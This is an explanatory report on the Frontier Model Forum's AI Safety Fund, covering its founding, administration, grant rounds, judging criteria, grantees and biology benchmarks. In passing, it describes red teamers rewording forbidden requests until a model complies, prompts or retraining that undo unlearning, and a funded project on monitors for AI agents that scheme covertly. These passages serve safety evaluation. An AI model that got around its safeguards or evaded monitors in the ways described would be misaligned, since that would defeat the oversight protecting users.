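# The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and research grants pooled by AI companies

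## What the AI Safety Fund is and why it was created

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of more than $10 million that pays researchers outside the big AI companies to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic partners. They acted through the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry body the four companies had founded that July. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the fund's size as $12 million and lists two rounds of grants, the first to 12 recipients and the second to 11.

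The Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit, and is legally a 501(c)(6), the US tax category that covers trade associations. Member companies pay for it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. It works on shared safety practices, the science of AI safety, and passing information about risks between companies, governments and researchers. It says it does not lobby. It focuses mainly on severe risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, less than a third of what the AI Safety Fund started with.

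### The basic terms

A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available. The Forum uses a more exact test to decide which companies may join. A model qualifies if it outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", either on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. Several companies can therefore have frontier models at the same time, even if one model is better than the rest. A model can also lose the status once a better one has been in wide use for a year. The Forum chose a broad definition because one limited to the current state of the art would have excluded companies with something to contribute.

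An evaluation is any test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give a model control of one computer on a closed network, plant a known security hole in another, and record whether the model finds and uses the hole.

A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test. The fund paid for one, the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot a virus experiment. It has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

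The Forum defines red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. In practice, a chemist might spend several days rewording a forbidden request, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, until the model produces the forbidden answer or the chemist runs out of ideas. The result is usually a list of weaknesses and how to reproduce them, which is useful for fixing a model but hard to compare across models.

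An uplift study measures how an AI model affects people's performance on a task. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find that the AI gives no help. They argue that the method fills a gap left by benchmarks, which mostly ignore how a person would use the model, and red teaming, which lacks the controlled comparison needed to show cause and effect.

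*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit on the main measure. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate made after the fact put its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a margin of error wide enough to include no advantage. Benchmark scores alone would have led people to expect a bigger gap, which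 is why such trials are worth running. This one tested mid-2025 models, so it provides little evidence about the stronger ones available now.

### The White House pledge

The companies tied the fund to a promise they had made three months earlier. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary safety commitments from seven US companies (Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). The seven were Amazon, Meta, Inflection and the Forum's four founders. They intended the commitments to hold until regulation covered the same issues.

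OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text of the voluntary commitments, three of which bear on the fund. In the first, the companies promised to red-team their models with help from independent experts and to advance research into evaluation, which they called "an open area of scientific inquiry". In the second, they promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and the Frontier Model Forum was founded that same month. A White House fact sheet, preserved in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, summarises the fourth as a commitment to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities in their AI systems".

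The companies cited this fourth commitment in their joint announcement in October, which appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). They described the fund as "an important part of fulfilling this commitment", reasoning that it would give people outside the companies money to evaluate frontier systems.

The fund fits the commitment more loosely than that sentence suggests. The full text commits the companies to setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to adding AI systems to their existing bug bounties. It does not mention research grants. A bounty pays someone who has already found a flaw in a particular product, whereas a grant pays in advance for work that may find none. OpenAI, for instance, now runs a Safety Bug Bounty that takes reports of planted text hijacking a user's AI agent. The companies could reasonably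 argue that some weaknesses only show up after somebody has spent months building a test for them, which no bounty hunter will do on the chance of a reward. But their promise to advance research on evaluation and red teaming describes the fund much better, and citing it would have made their case stronger.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their word. The paper scores the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using what each had made public by the end of that year. On the commitment about outside reporting, the average score was 34.4%, and eight companies got zero. That score depended on whether a company ran bounties, contests or prizes and whether its bug bounty covered AI, so paying into a grant fund might not have earned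 a company any points. The Forum's six members, including Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, averaged 74.4% across all eight commitments, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, though this may only mean that careful companies join the Forum.

In 2026 OpenAI, one of the founders, called for mandatory national rules, arguing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

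### The announcement of October 2023

The Forum announced the fund a week before the British government's summit on AI safety, as Information Age's *$10m AI Safety Fund launched by GenAI consortium* noted. The same day, it introduced its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had run an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Besides the four companies, the announcement listed the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as contributors. According to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed any money. The total was "over $10 million in initial funding", with no breakdown by contributor, and the companies said they expected other partners to add to it.

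The fund was open to independent researchers anywhere in the world who were affiliated with academic institutions, research institutions or startups. The companies said it would focus primarily on new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques for the "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". That focus is narrower than the fund's name suggests, since much AI safety research is about making models behave well rather than measuring their dangers. The companies reasoned that better tests would raise safety standards and show industry, governments and civil society which controls they needed.

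The first grants were also limited to research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. A grantee who finds a dangerous capability therefore finds it when people are already using the model, and the decision whether to release the model rests on tests that the fund does not pay for.

The companies gave the Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, the job of administering the fund and promised a call for proposals within a few months. In December, the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) repeated the promise and set the date as early 2024. The first open calls came out near the end of 2024.

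### Why outside researchers needed the money

The companies said they created the fund because AI capabilities had advanced quickly, the advances were speeding up, and academic safety research had a gap to close. They did not say why universities and nonprofits could not close it with the money they had, but much of the reason is the cost of the research.

The laboratory study by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and ran for 39 sessions of four hours each. That is nearly 24,000 hours of people's time if everyone attends, all of it in a fully equipped laboratory with containment for moderately hazardous organisms. Uplift studies are often somewhat smaller. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 of them with the researchers involved and found a median of 110 participants. Benchmarks need less space and fewer people, but specialists still have to write hundreds of questions, and other specialists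 have to check the answers. In its request for biosecurity proposals, *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, the AI Safety Fund said it expected to pay $350,000 to $600,000 per project.

Work like this has few natural funders. Once a benchmark is available to every company, a company that funded it alone has also helped its rivals, who can use it without having contributed. A researcher who takes money directly from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models has a conflict of interest, because bad results would embarrass the company that decides on the next grant.

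A pooled fund is one answer to both difficulties. Several companies pay into it, and it makes grants in its own name, so no single company pays a given researcher. Several users share the cost of a test that everyone can use. A researcher who finds something damaging about one company's model does not have to ask that company to renew the grant. Researchers therefore depend less on any one company, but they still depend on the industry as a whole, except for whatever share philanthropists contribute.

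Outside testers also need more than money. The models in the laboratory study ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Developers usually control those filters, and a grant alone does not get them switched off.

### Timeline

- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sign the White House commitments and found the Frontier Model Forum.
- 25 October 2023: The four companies and their philanthropic partners announce the fund.
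- April 2024: The fund announces its first grants, to researchers it had approached itself, and promises to name them in July.
- November 2024: The fund names its first grantees and announces a coming funding opportunity.
- December 2024: Open calls are out, with January 2025 deadlines that Opportunity Desk (2024) listed as the 20th for biosecurity and cybersecurity and the 31st for AI agents and synthetic content.
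- 12 May 2025: The Meridian Institute (2025) announces that it is closing; the Forum, which dates this news to June, takes over the fund.
- 11 December 2025: The Forum names 11 more grantees, from over 100 proposals, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
- August 2026: The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still shows two rounds of grants, with the remaining money set aside for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks and no date for a further call.

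## Who has run the fund

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, administered the AI Safety Fund from October 2023 until mid-2025. When Meridian ran out of money and closed, the Frontier Model Forum took over, and it has managed the fund directly since.

### Meridian and the advisory committee

Meridian started in 1997 and worked on issues including climate, food systems, public health and disaster risk. It specialized in getting people who disagreed to work together. It was also a fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent its legal status and bookkeeping to projects that had none of their own.

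Meridian did not list AI among its subjects, so it would have needed technical advice. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies said that an advisory committee of independent outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience would support Meridian's work. People from the industry therefore had a role from the start, even though the fund described its administration as independent.

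Neither Meridian nor the Forum has published who sat on the committee, how many of its members came from AI companies, or whether it could approve or veto a grant. The last point matters most, because if the committee voted on applications, company employees may have helped choose the researchers who would test their employers' products. If it only gave advice, Meridian made the decisions. The only task on record is minor. In a notice the Forum published in April 2024, the fund said it would consider further ways of sharing the research "with guidance from an Advisory Committee".

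There may also have been plans for a second body. In the October 2023 announcement, the Forum promised an Advisory Board to guide its own strategy. Meridian used almost the same sentence in its launch notice, which the grants directory Granted AI reproduces, but promised the board for the fund. Perhaps somebody at Meridian adapted the Forum's text and changed the name. The Forum's 2025 annual report lists its board of directors but no advisory board for the Forum or the fund.

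The sources also differ on the administrator's name. The October announcement uses "Meridian Institute", while Meridian's launch notice uses "Meridian Prime". The April 2024 notice describes each as the independent administrator. The fund's calls for proposals at the end of that year went out under the name Meridian Prime, including Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents. The University of California, Santa Cruz listed Meridian Prime as the funder in a notice to its researchers (UCSC, 2024).

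Neither organisation's public documents on the fund explain how Meridian Prime was related to the Meridian Institute. It could have been a subsidiary, a separate nonprofit or another name for the same body. This mattered to grantees because a grant agreement binds the legal entity that signed it, and the Meridian Institute did not mention Meridian Prime when it announced its closure.

### Meridian's closure

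The Meridian Institute announced on 12 May 2025 that it would wind down. It attributed its financial crisis to a drop in new projects and a shortage of money for US nonprofits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, blamed recent shifts in government policy for worsening its already weak finances and said, "We're out of runway." Meridian did not mention the AI Safety Fund or suggest that the fund was connected to the closure.

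Meridian allowed four months for the transition and aimed to finish by the end of September. Most of the staff would lose their jobs, and the general counsel, Laurie Ristino, would run what remained. Meridian would complete its contracts, try to hand some projects to other organisations, and find new sponsors for the bodies it sponsored. It was still looking for money to pay for the transition.

This came at a bad time for the fund, which had stopped accepting proposals for its second round in January and had not yet announced any winners.

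In a short notice on its website, the AI Safety Fund said it had moved to the Forum because the Forum would bring "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to new safety priorities. This is plausible, since an organisation that regularly brings together the companies' safety staff should have a good idea of which tests they lack. But the fund had previously advertised its independence from the companies, and further down the same page it still described itself as "independently administered by Meridian". It did not say whether anyone had considered moving the fund to another nonprofit or a university instead.

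The Forum has not given a date for the handover, and it dates Meridian's announcement to June rather than May. By 13 June, though, it had published an update that referred to "our grant-making work" and gave a Forum email address for questions about the fund. In the same update, it said it was paying for a large laboratory study together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The Forum presented that study separately from its work with the fund, so some research it supports is not the fund's.

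### The Forum's legal form, board and fees

The Forum is exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar associations. Such associations exist to promote the shared interests of their members' line of business, and they may not pay out their earnings to private individuals. Charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3), have to serve the public.

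A trade association can still pay for research that benefits everyone, and the Frontier Model Forum says its work provides public benefits. However, donors cannot deduct a gift to a trade association as a charitable contribution. A private foundation, such as the Packard Foundation, can make a grant to one, but it must by law check how the association spends the money. Neither the Forum nor the fund's philanthropic donors have published what happened to the philanthropic share when the fund moved.

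The companies control the Forum through its board. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax returns of US nonprofits, has the Forum's return for July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum told the tax authorities that it has a single class of voting members and that each of them may appoint one director. By the 2025 annual report there were six member companies and six directors:

| Company | Director | Job at the company |
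|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of global AI and machine learning, Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice president and chief responsible AI officer |
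| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

Most of these are policy jobs, and none is a research job. The philanthropists who helped pay for the fund have no seat. Amazon and Meta each have one, although the Forum lists only its four founders as corporate supporters of the fund.

The tax return lists four of that year's five voting directors as independent. On this form, "independent" mainly means that a director takes no pay from the Forum and does no business with it, so employees of the member companies can qualify. The fifth director was Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who draws a salary from it.

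The return also describes a conflict-of-interest policy. Every director signs a statement each year promising to comply, and certain people must disclose their financial interests and family relationships. These rules deal with private interests, and the Forum has not published a rule on what a director should do when the Forum is considering a grant to test a model made by that director's company.

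Membership fees brought in $2 million in the year to June 2024, and operating revenue rose to $3 million the year after. That averages $500,000 per company, with four founders in the first year and six members in the second, but the Forum has not published what each company pays. According to the Forum's 2024 *Membership* page, a company had to commit to at least three years of financial support and show that it supported third-party evaluations and that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's release.

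Meserole was the Forum's only employee until March 2024, and the Forum spent just over $1 million in total in the year to June 2024. A fund ten times that size would have been a lot for two people to run, which may be one reason the companies gave the job to Meridian. Neither the return nor the 2025 annual report shows who at the Forum now works on the fund.

### Who decides what

Most of the steps between a donor's money and a researcher's grant are undocumented under both managers.

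| Step | Under Meridian | Under the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the money | Unpublished, but it was not in the Forum's accounts in June 2024 | The Forum says it manages the fund directly; it has not published the balance |
| Setting topics | Meridian Prime issued the calls; who chose the topics is unpublished | The Forum has announced a focus on urgent bottlenecks; who will choose them is unpublished |
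| Picking reviewers | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Approving grants | Unpublished, including any part the advisory committee played | The Forum says it awarded the second round; who made the final choice is unpublished |
| Announcing results | The fund, on its own website | The Forum |

The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024 reports no contributions, no grants and year-end total assets of about $1 million, so the Forum cannot have been holding a fund of more than $10 million at that point. Meridian is the obvious alternative, though neither organisation has published accounts for the fund. The second round of grants went out in a month covered by the return for the year to June 2026, which should show whether the Forum paid them from its own accounts.

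The calls for proposals mention "our grant evaluators" but don't name them. The biosecurity call has a footer left over from another file, dated May 2024, with the words "draft AISF terms of reference" and then "technical revie", where the line breaks off. Somebody had evidently started writing rules for a technical review six months before the call went out. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has released those rules.

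The biggest gap is who chose the second group of grantees. In its December 2025 announcement, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the 11 projects "were selected" through "a rigorous review process", but did not say who selected them. In the annual report, it wrote that "the FMF awarded" the grants in November 2025. That could mean that the Forum chose the winners, or that Meridian had already chosen them and the Forum signed the agreements and paid the grants.

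The dates fit either reading. Meridian had more than three months between the last deadline and its closure notice, which is long enough to review 100 proposals. The fund's transition notice also said only that the Forum would share the round's "funding outcomes", which could mean that only the announcement remained. But the grants did not go out until November, after Meridian's planned closing date. If Meridian had settled the list in May, six months is a long time for paperwork, though moving the money and redrafting the contracts could account for some of it. Meridian's reviewers may also have drawn up a shortlist from which the Forum chose.

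Who made the final choice matters because Meridian Prime had told applicants in its calls for proposals that "The AISF is independent of its funders" and that criticising those funders would not rule anyone out. It also made eligibility depend on the fund's own conflict-of-interest policy. If the Forum made the final choice, an organisation whose board comes entirely from AI companies, four of them funders, decided who won. The Forum has not said whether it kept the advisory committee, the conflict-of-interest policy or the promise about critics after the transfer.

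### Changes in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum has announced no change in 2026 to how it runs the fund. In August, the Forum still described itself on its page about the fund as managing the money directly. Its *Publications* page lists work from 2026 on cyber risks, biological tools and the security of AI agents, but nothing about the fund after the grants announcement of December 2025.

Three of the four founders have also been planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to launch the body, which would have no government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies modelled it on FINRA, the body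 through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan does not list research grants among its tasks, and neither the three companies nor the Forum has announced any role for it in the AI Safety Fund.

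## How grants were offered, judged and awarded

In the first of its two rounds, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself. For the second, it published three calls for proposals, which drew more than 100 applications and led to 11 grants.

### The invited round

The Frontier Model Forum announced the first round of grants on 1 April 2024. They went to "solicited grantees", researchers whom the fund had approached without an open competition. These researchers would develop new ways to measure the capabilities and risks of frontier models through evaluations, red teaming and benchmarking. The fund limited their work to deployed models and promised to name the grantees in July.

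In late August the Frontier Model Forum listed "completing an initial round of the AI Safety Fund" among its early achievements, but the fund had not yet named any recipients. It published the names in November, four months late.

The companies had promised a call for proposals, but the fund started with invitations, and the April notice from Meridian Prime, its administrator, did not explain why. Limited staff may be part of the reason. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit with its own $12 million grant programme, only considers researchers nominated by experts, which it attributes in *Grantmaking* to "limited evaluation capacity". A new fund run by an organisation with no background in AI could easily have had the same problem.

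Funding by invitation is fast. By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had reported two finished benchmarks, one on virology from SecureBio and one on bacterial threats from the research company Nemesys Insights. Both must have come from the invited round, because the fund had not yet awarded any other grants. The invited round therefore produced finished work within about 14 months of its announcement, while the open round took about a year to get from the call to the grants. Invitations also save a lot of work for people whose applications would have been rejected. For research on dangerous biology, it can also make sense to go straight to a group that already knows how to handle the material.

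In an invited round, a funder can only invite people it has heard of. Without competing proposals, it also has no direct way to check whether someone else would have done the work better or for less. Outsiders can't check either, since there are no rejected applicants who might complain. This is awkward for a fund financed by the companies whose models it tests. A researcher known for criticising those companies could not have told whether the fund had decided against inviting them or had never considered them.

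### The three open calls

Meridian Prime opened the calls on cybersecurity and biosecurity on 18 November 2024, with proposals due on 20 January 2025. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and planned to fund 8 to 10 projects across the two subjects, or more if the proposals were good enough. A third call, on AI agents and synthetic media, ran from 16 December to 31 January, with a limit of $500,000 per project and no target number of projects.

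Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could apply. The fund accepted applicants from most of the world but, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs, could not pay anyone in a country under comprehensive US sanctions. Applicants could let the fund share their proposal with other philanthropists, who might support it if the fund turned it down.

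In the cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime asked for four kinds of work. The first was realistic tests of whether models can find and exploit new weaknesses, automate an attack with many steps, or adapt existing attack code. The second was uplift studies, with participants who resemble the people of interest and several comparison groups, such as people using ordinary software tools, the internet or an expert coach. This design is more informative than comparing people with and without AI, because it shows whether the model is better than the help they could already get. The third was tests of phishing and similar deception, designed with psychologists, and the fourth was better methods for forecasting how AI will change the cost and number of attacks.

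On biosecurity, Meridian Prime mostly wanted to know how much models could help someone misuse biology. It asked for tests of whether models could act as research assistants, help hide a project from suppliers and laboratories that might notice it, or help someone get around controls on dangerous pathogens. It also asked about models working with biodesign tools, specialised programs for designing biological molecules.

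The biosecurity call also invited work on two kinds of fix. One was unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Meridian Prime noted that users could usually recover knowledge removed by existing methods, through clever prompts or further training. The other was making open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, resistant to retraining that removes their safeguards. Outside researchers cannot do either kind of work directly on the companies' closed models because they do not have the weights. They would mostly have to use open models, although the fund was set up to test frontier models.

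The third call moved further from the fund's original focus on dangerous capabilities. Meridian Prime asked for ways to give AI agents cryptographically verifiable identities, so that a business dealing with an agent can tell whose it is and whether somebody has tampered with it. It also asked for records of what agents do inside an organisation, methods for spotting unexpected behaviour, and scalable oversight, which means using AI and other tools to help people supervise systems they could not check unaided. It asked researchers working on synthetic media to test whether attackers can remove or forge the watermarks, signed metadata and digital fingerprints that mark where an image, recording or text came from.

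### The judging criteria

All three calls used the same eight criteria, with small changes for the subject.

| Criterion | What the proposal needed |
|---|---|
| Impact | Results that could improve safety measures and work in practice |
| Feasibility | A timeline with milestones, and plans for likely problems |
| Relevance | A direct application to frontier models, and an account of earlier research |
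| Peer review | A plan for getting feedback from other researchers and using it |
| Technical qualifications | A record in AI safety and the subject area, including degrees and publications |
| Ethics | Safety protocols, secure handling of data, and a plan for dangerous discoveries |
| Equity | An explanation of how the project would advance equity and diversity in research |
| Accessibility | Open-source release, or a reason for restricting access |

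Meridian Prime did not publish weights or a scoring scale for these criteria, so applicants could not tell how much the equity statement counted relative to the quality of the test.

Meridian Prime sensibly made an exception to the qualifications criterion for people without a track record if their project was especially promising and well defined, and suggested that they name experienced advisers. Without this exception, the criterion would have favoured groups that already had grants, since a grant helps build a track record. The fund still gave grants to groups it already knew. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both won again in the second round, and Apollo Research, another winner, had written one of the papers on the biosecurity call's reading list. That could be favouritism, but few groups are able to do this work.

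The biosecurity call's eligibility rules allowed projects on applications of frontier models or on "relevant tools, such as BDTs" (biodesign tools), but the relevance criterion required projects to apply directly to frontier models. A proposal to study a protein design program on its own would therefore have been eligible but might have scored badly.

### The conflict-of-interest policy and grant agreement

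Applicants had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign its grant agreement. Meridian Prime linked to both documents in the calls for proposals. A university usually needs its legal office to read the agreement before it can confirm this, which creates extra work for applicants who are then rejected but should save time once grants are awarded.

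The calls do not summarise either document, so applicants could not learn from them whether, for instance, a consultant to one of the funding companies could apply, who would own a finished dataset, or whether the fund could ask to see a paper before publication. The agreement's file name marks it as the second-round version, so the invited researchers may have signed different terms. The Forum has not said whether the winners signed this version after it took over.

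The fund's criteria made open release of results the default, and researchers had to justify any restriction by pointing to a risk of harm or a loss of privacy. They also needed a procedure for handling sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. Under the ethics criterion, a biosecurity team could not mislead an outside laboratory into taking part in a test without its informed consent. This matters for research on whether a model can help someone fool a laboratory, because the most realistic test would be to try to fool one.

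The fund's April 2024 notice promised that research outcomes would be "publicly available on the website", with no exception for harmful material. The first two known projects showed that the exception added later was necessary. SecureBio's virology questions went to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. In June 2025 the bacterial dataset was still waiting for an information hazard review, a check on whether publishing it would help someone do harm.

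### One proposal, from call to announcement

Suppose a university computer security group wants to measure how much an AI model helps junior analysts break into a test network. It plans to compare three groups of analysts, one with the model, one with ordinary software tools and one with a human coach.

The call opens on 18 November 2024, and applicants have one week to send in questions. The group may well miss that deadline. The office that handles foundation grants at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent the call to researchers on 4 December, nine days after questions were due (UCSC, 2024). Meridian Prime posts its answers on 9 December. The group then has six weeks, including Christmas, to design the experiment, write a safety protocol, find advisers if its record is short, and meet the university's internal deadline. It submits on 20 January 2025.

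The timetable in the call for proposals ended with the submission deadline, so applicants had no date for a decision. By June, the Meridian Institute had announced that it was closing. The AI Safety Fund then posted a notice that the Forum would share the results, but gave no date. The Forum awarded the grants in November and named the winners on 11 December, 325 days after the deadline. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has published when it told individual applicants the results.

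If the group wins a grant, it has a year to do the work. Its results would come out around the end of 2026, two years after the call.

Other funders have aimed to be much faster. Britain's AI Safety Institute closed a call for grants on systemic AI safety on 26 November 2024. It planned to make final decisions by mid-January and start funding projects on 5 February, 16 days after the AI Safety Fund's first deadline. Astralis Foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its 2026 call for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. These are plans, and funders do miss deadlines. But Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on AI and other long-term risks, had a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. Its grants averaged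 about $37,000, so each decision mattered less.

Meridian's closure must explain some of the delay, but not the months between the deadline and the news of the closure. Those months alone far exceeded the eight weeks Astralis allows for the whole process.

### Who won

With 11 grants from over 100 proposals, the success rate was a little under 11%. That is low but not unusual for the field. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60, or about 7%. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of applications, but its grants were much smaller.

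The Alignment Project, however, required less work from the applicants it rejected. It assessed shorter first applications, selected 101, and asked only those applicants for full proposals, which its staff helped them improve. The AI Safety Fund's calls describe a single stage, so the roughly nine in ten applicants it rejected had already prepared everything in the table of criteria. That work was wasted unless another funder picked up their proposal.

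The table below lists all 11 projects that the Frontier Model Forum announced for the second round and two of the 12 from the first. The Forum has not said which call each second-round project answered, so the subjects are based on the projects' titles. Some titles are shortened.

| Institution | Round | Project | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | First | Virology Capabilities Test | Biology: help with virus experiments |
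| Nemesys Insights | First | Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation | Biology: bacterial threats |
| California Institute of Technology | Second | AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel | Biology: detecting dangerous proteins |
| Faculty AI | Second | Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks | Biology: automated red teaming |
| FutureHouse | Second | Pioneering AI-Driven Experimental Design | Science: benchmarks for designing experiments |
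| SecureBio | Second | Evaluations to Assess Agent AIs' Execution of Tasks That Could Enable Large-scale Harm | Agents: dangerous tasks |
| Morgan State University | Second | Evaluating AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Operations | Cybersecurity: people with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | Second | ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study | Cybersecurity: industrial control systems |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Second | Cybersecurity Risk Evaluations of AI Agents with Computer Interaction Capabilities | Cybersecurity: agents that operate computers |
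| Apollo Research | Second | Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents | Agents: catching covert misbehaviour |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Second | Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks | Agents: supervising groups of agents |
| University of Toronto | Second | Analyzing the Emergent Role of Sanctioning in Regulating Multi-Agent LLM Systems | Agents: how groups of agents enforce rules |
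| FAR.AI | Second | Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models | General: safety against hostile users |

The second-round grants total more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. That average is well within the range given in the calls, so the fund did not make grants smaller in order to fund more projects.

None of the second-round titles mentions synthetic media, although the fund had asked for research on it, and none mentions agent identities, unlearning or forecasting. The fund may have received weak proposals on these subjects, or reviewers may have preferred direct tests of dangerous capabilities. It is hard to tell because the Forum has not published how many proposals each call attracted. About seven of the 11 projects look like biosecurity or cybersecurity work, slightly fewer than the 8 to 10 the fund had planned for those two subjects.

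### The one-year limit and the delay

A one-year limit makes sense for research on models that companies replace every few months. It pushes researchers to publish while the model they tested is still in use, and keeps the fund from tying up money in projects that have become outdated.

A one-year grant is too short to support a doctoral student through a degree, and recruiting participants and getting ethical approval can take up much of the year. Checking by other researchers, which the criteria required applicants to plan for, takes more time still. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* funds some projects for several years but may pay in instalments, with later payments depending on progress. A funder can then stop paying for a project that newer models have made pointless, without requiring every project to finish in 12 months.

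The fund's delay removed much of the benefit of its limit. Suppose the university group chose the best model available in January 2025. To meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model when the project ended in late 2026, that model would have to outperform every model that had been in wide use since late 2025. It almost certainly would not, so the group would have spent its grant testing a model that the fund's own manager no longer considered a frontier model.

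A sensible group would switch to a newer model before starting. The fund did not specify in its calls whether grantees may do this, but it has no obvious reason to object. If the new model solves the planned tasks easily, the group will need harder tasks, and perhaps more experienced participants to attempt them. Some of the people named in the proposal may also have left by then, since few universities can keep a researcher waiting 11 months when the chance of a grant is one in ten.

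The effect of a delay depends on the type of research. Benchmarks remain fairly useful because researchers can run the same questions on a new model in a few days, at least until models answer nearly all of them correctly. Red-teaming results go out of date more easily, since the next version of a model may not have the same weakness, though an automated method like the one Faculty AI proposed can be run again. Delays affect uplift studies most, because researchers have to repeat the whole experiment with new participants to learn whether a newer model helps people more. At least two of the 11 second-round projects, those at Morgan State and Nemesys Insights, compare people's performance with and without AI.

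## Research on biological risks

The AI Safety Fund's two finished biology benchmarks and the Frontier Model Forum's separate laboratory trial have produced mixed results. The best AI models now outscore every expert who has taken the virology benchmark. On the bacterial benchmark, one model gave mostly accurate answers that were often too incomplete to act on. In the laboratory trial, access to AI made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the work.

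### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who took part in the testing. Many of the questions came from problems the virologists had run into in their own experiments. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next, as TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains.

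The developers wanted to test knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find with a web search. Other experts reviewed the questions. The test covers methods with dual-use potential, meaning that both a vaccine researcher and someone misusing a virus might need them. It leaves out openly hazardous material. It also leaves out general molecular biology, because such questions would measure little that is specific to virology.

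The researchers also gave the test to human virologists. Each answered questions from their own specialty that they had not helped write or review. This was fair to them, since few virologists know the whole field.

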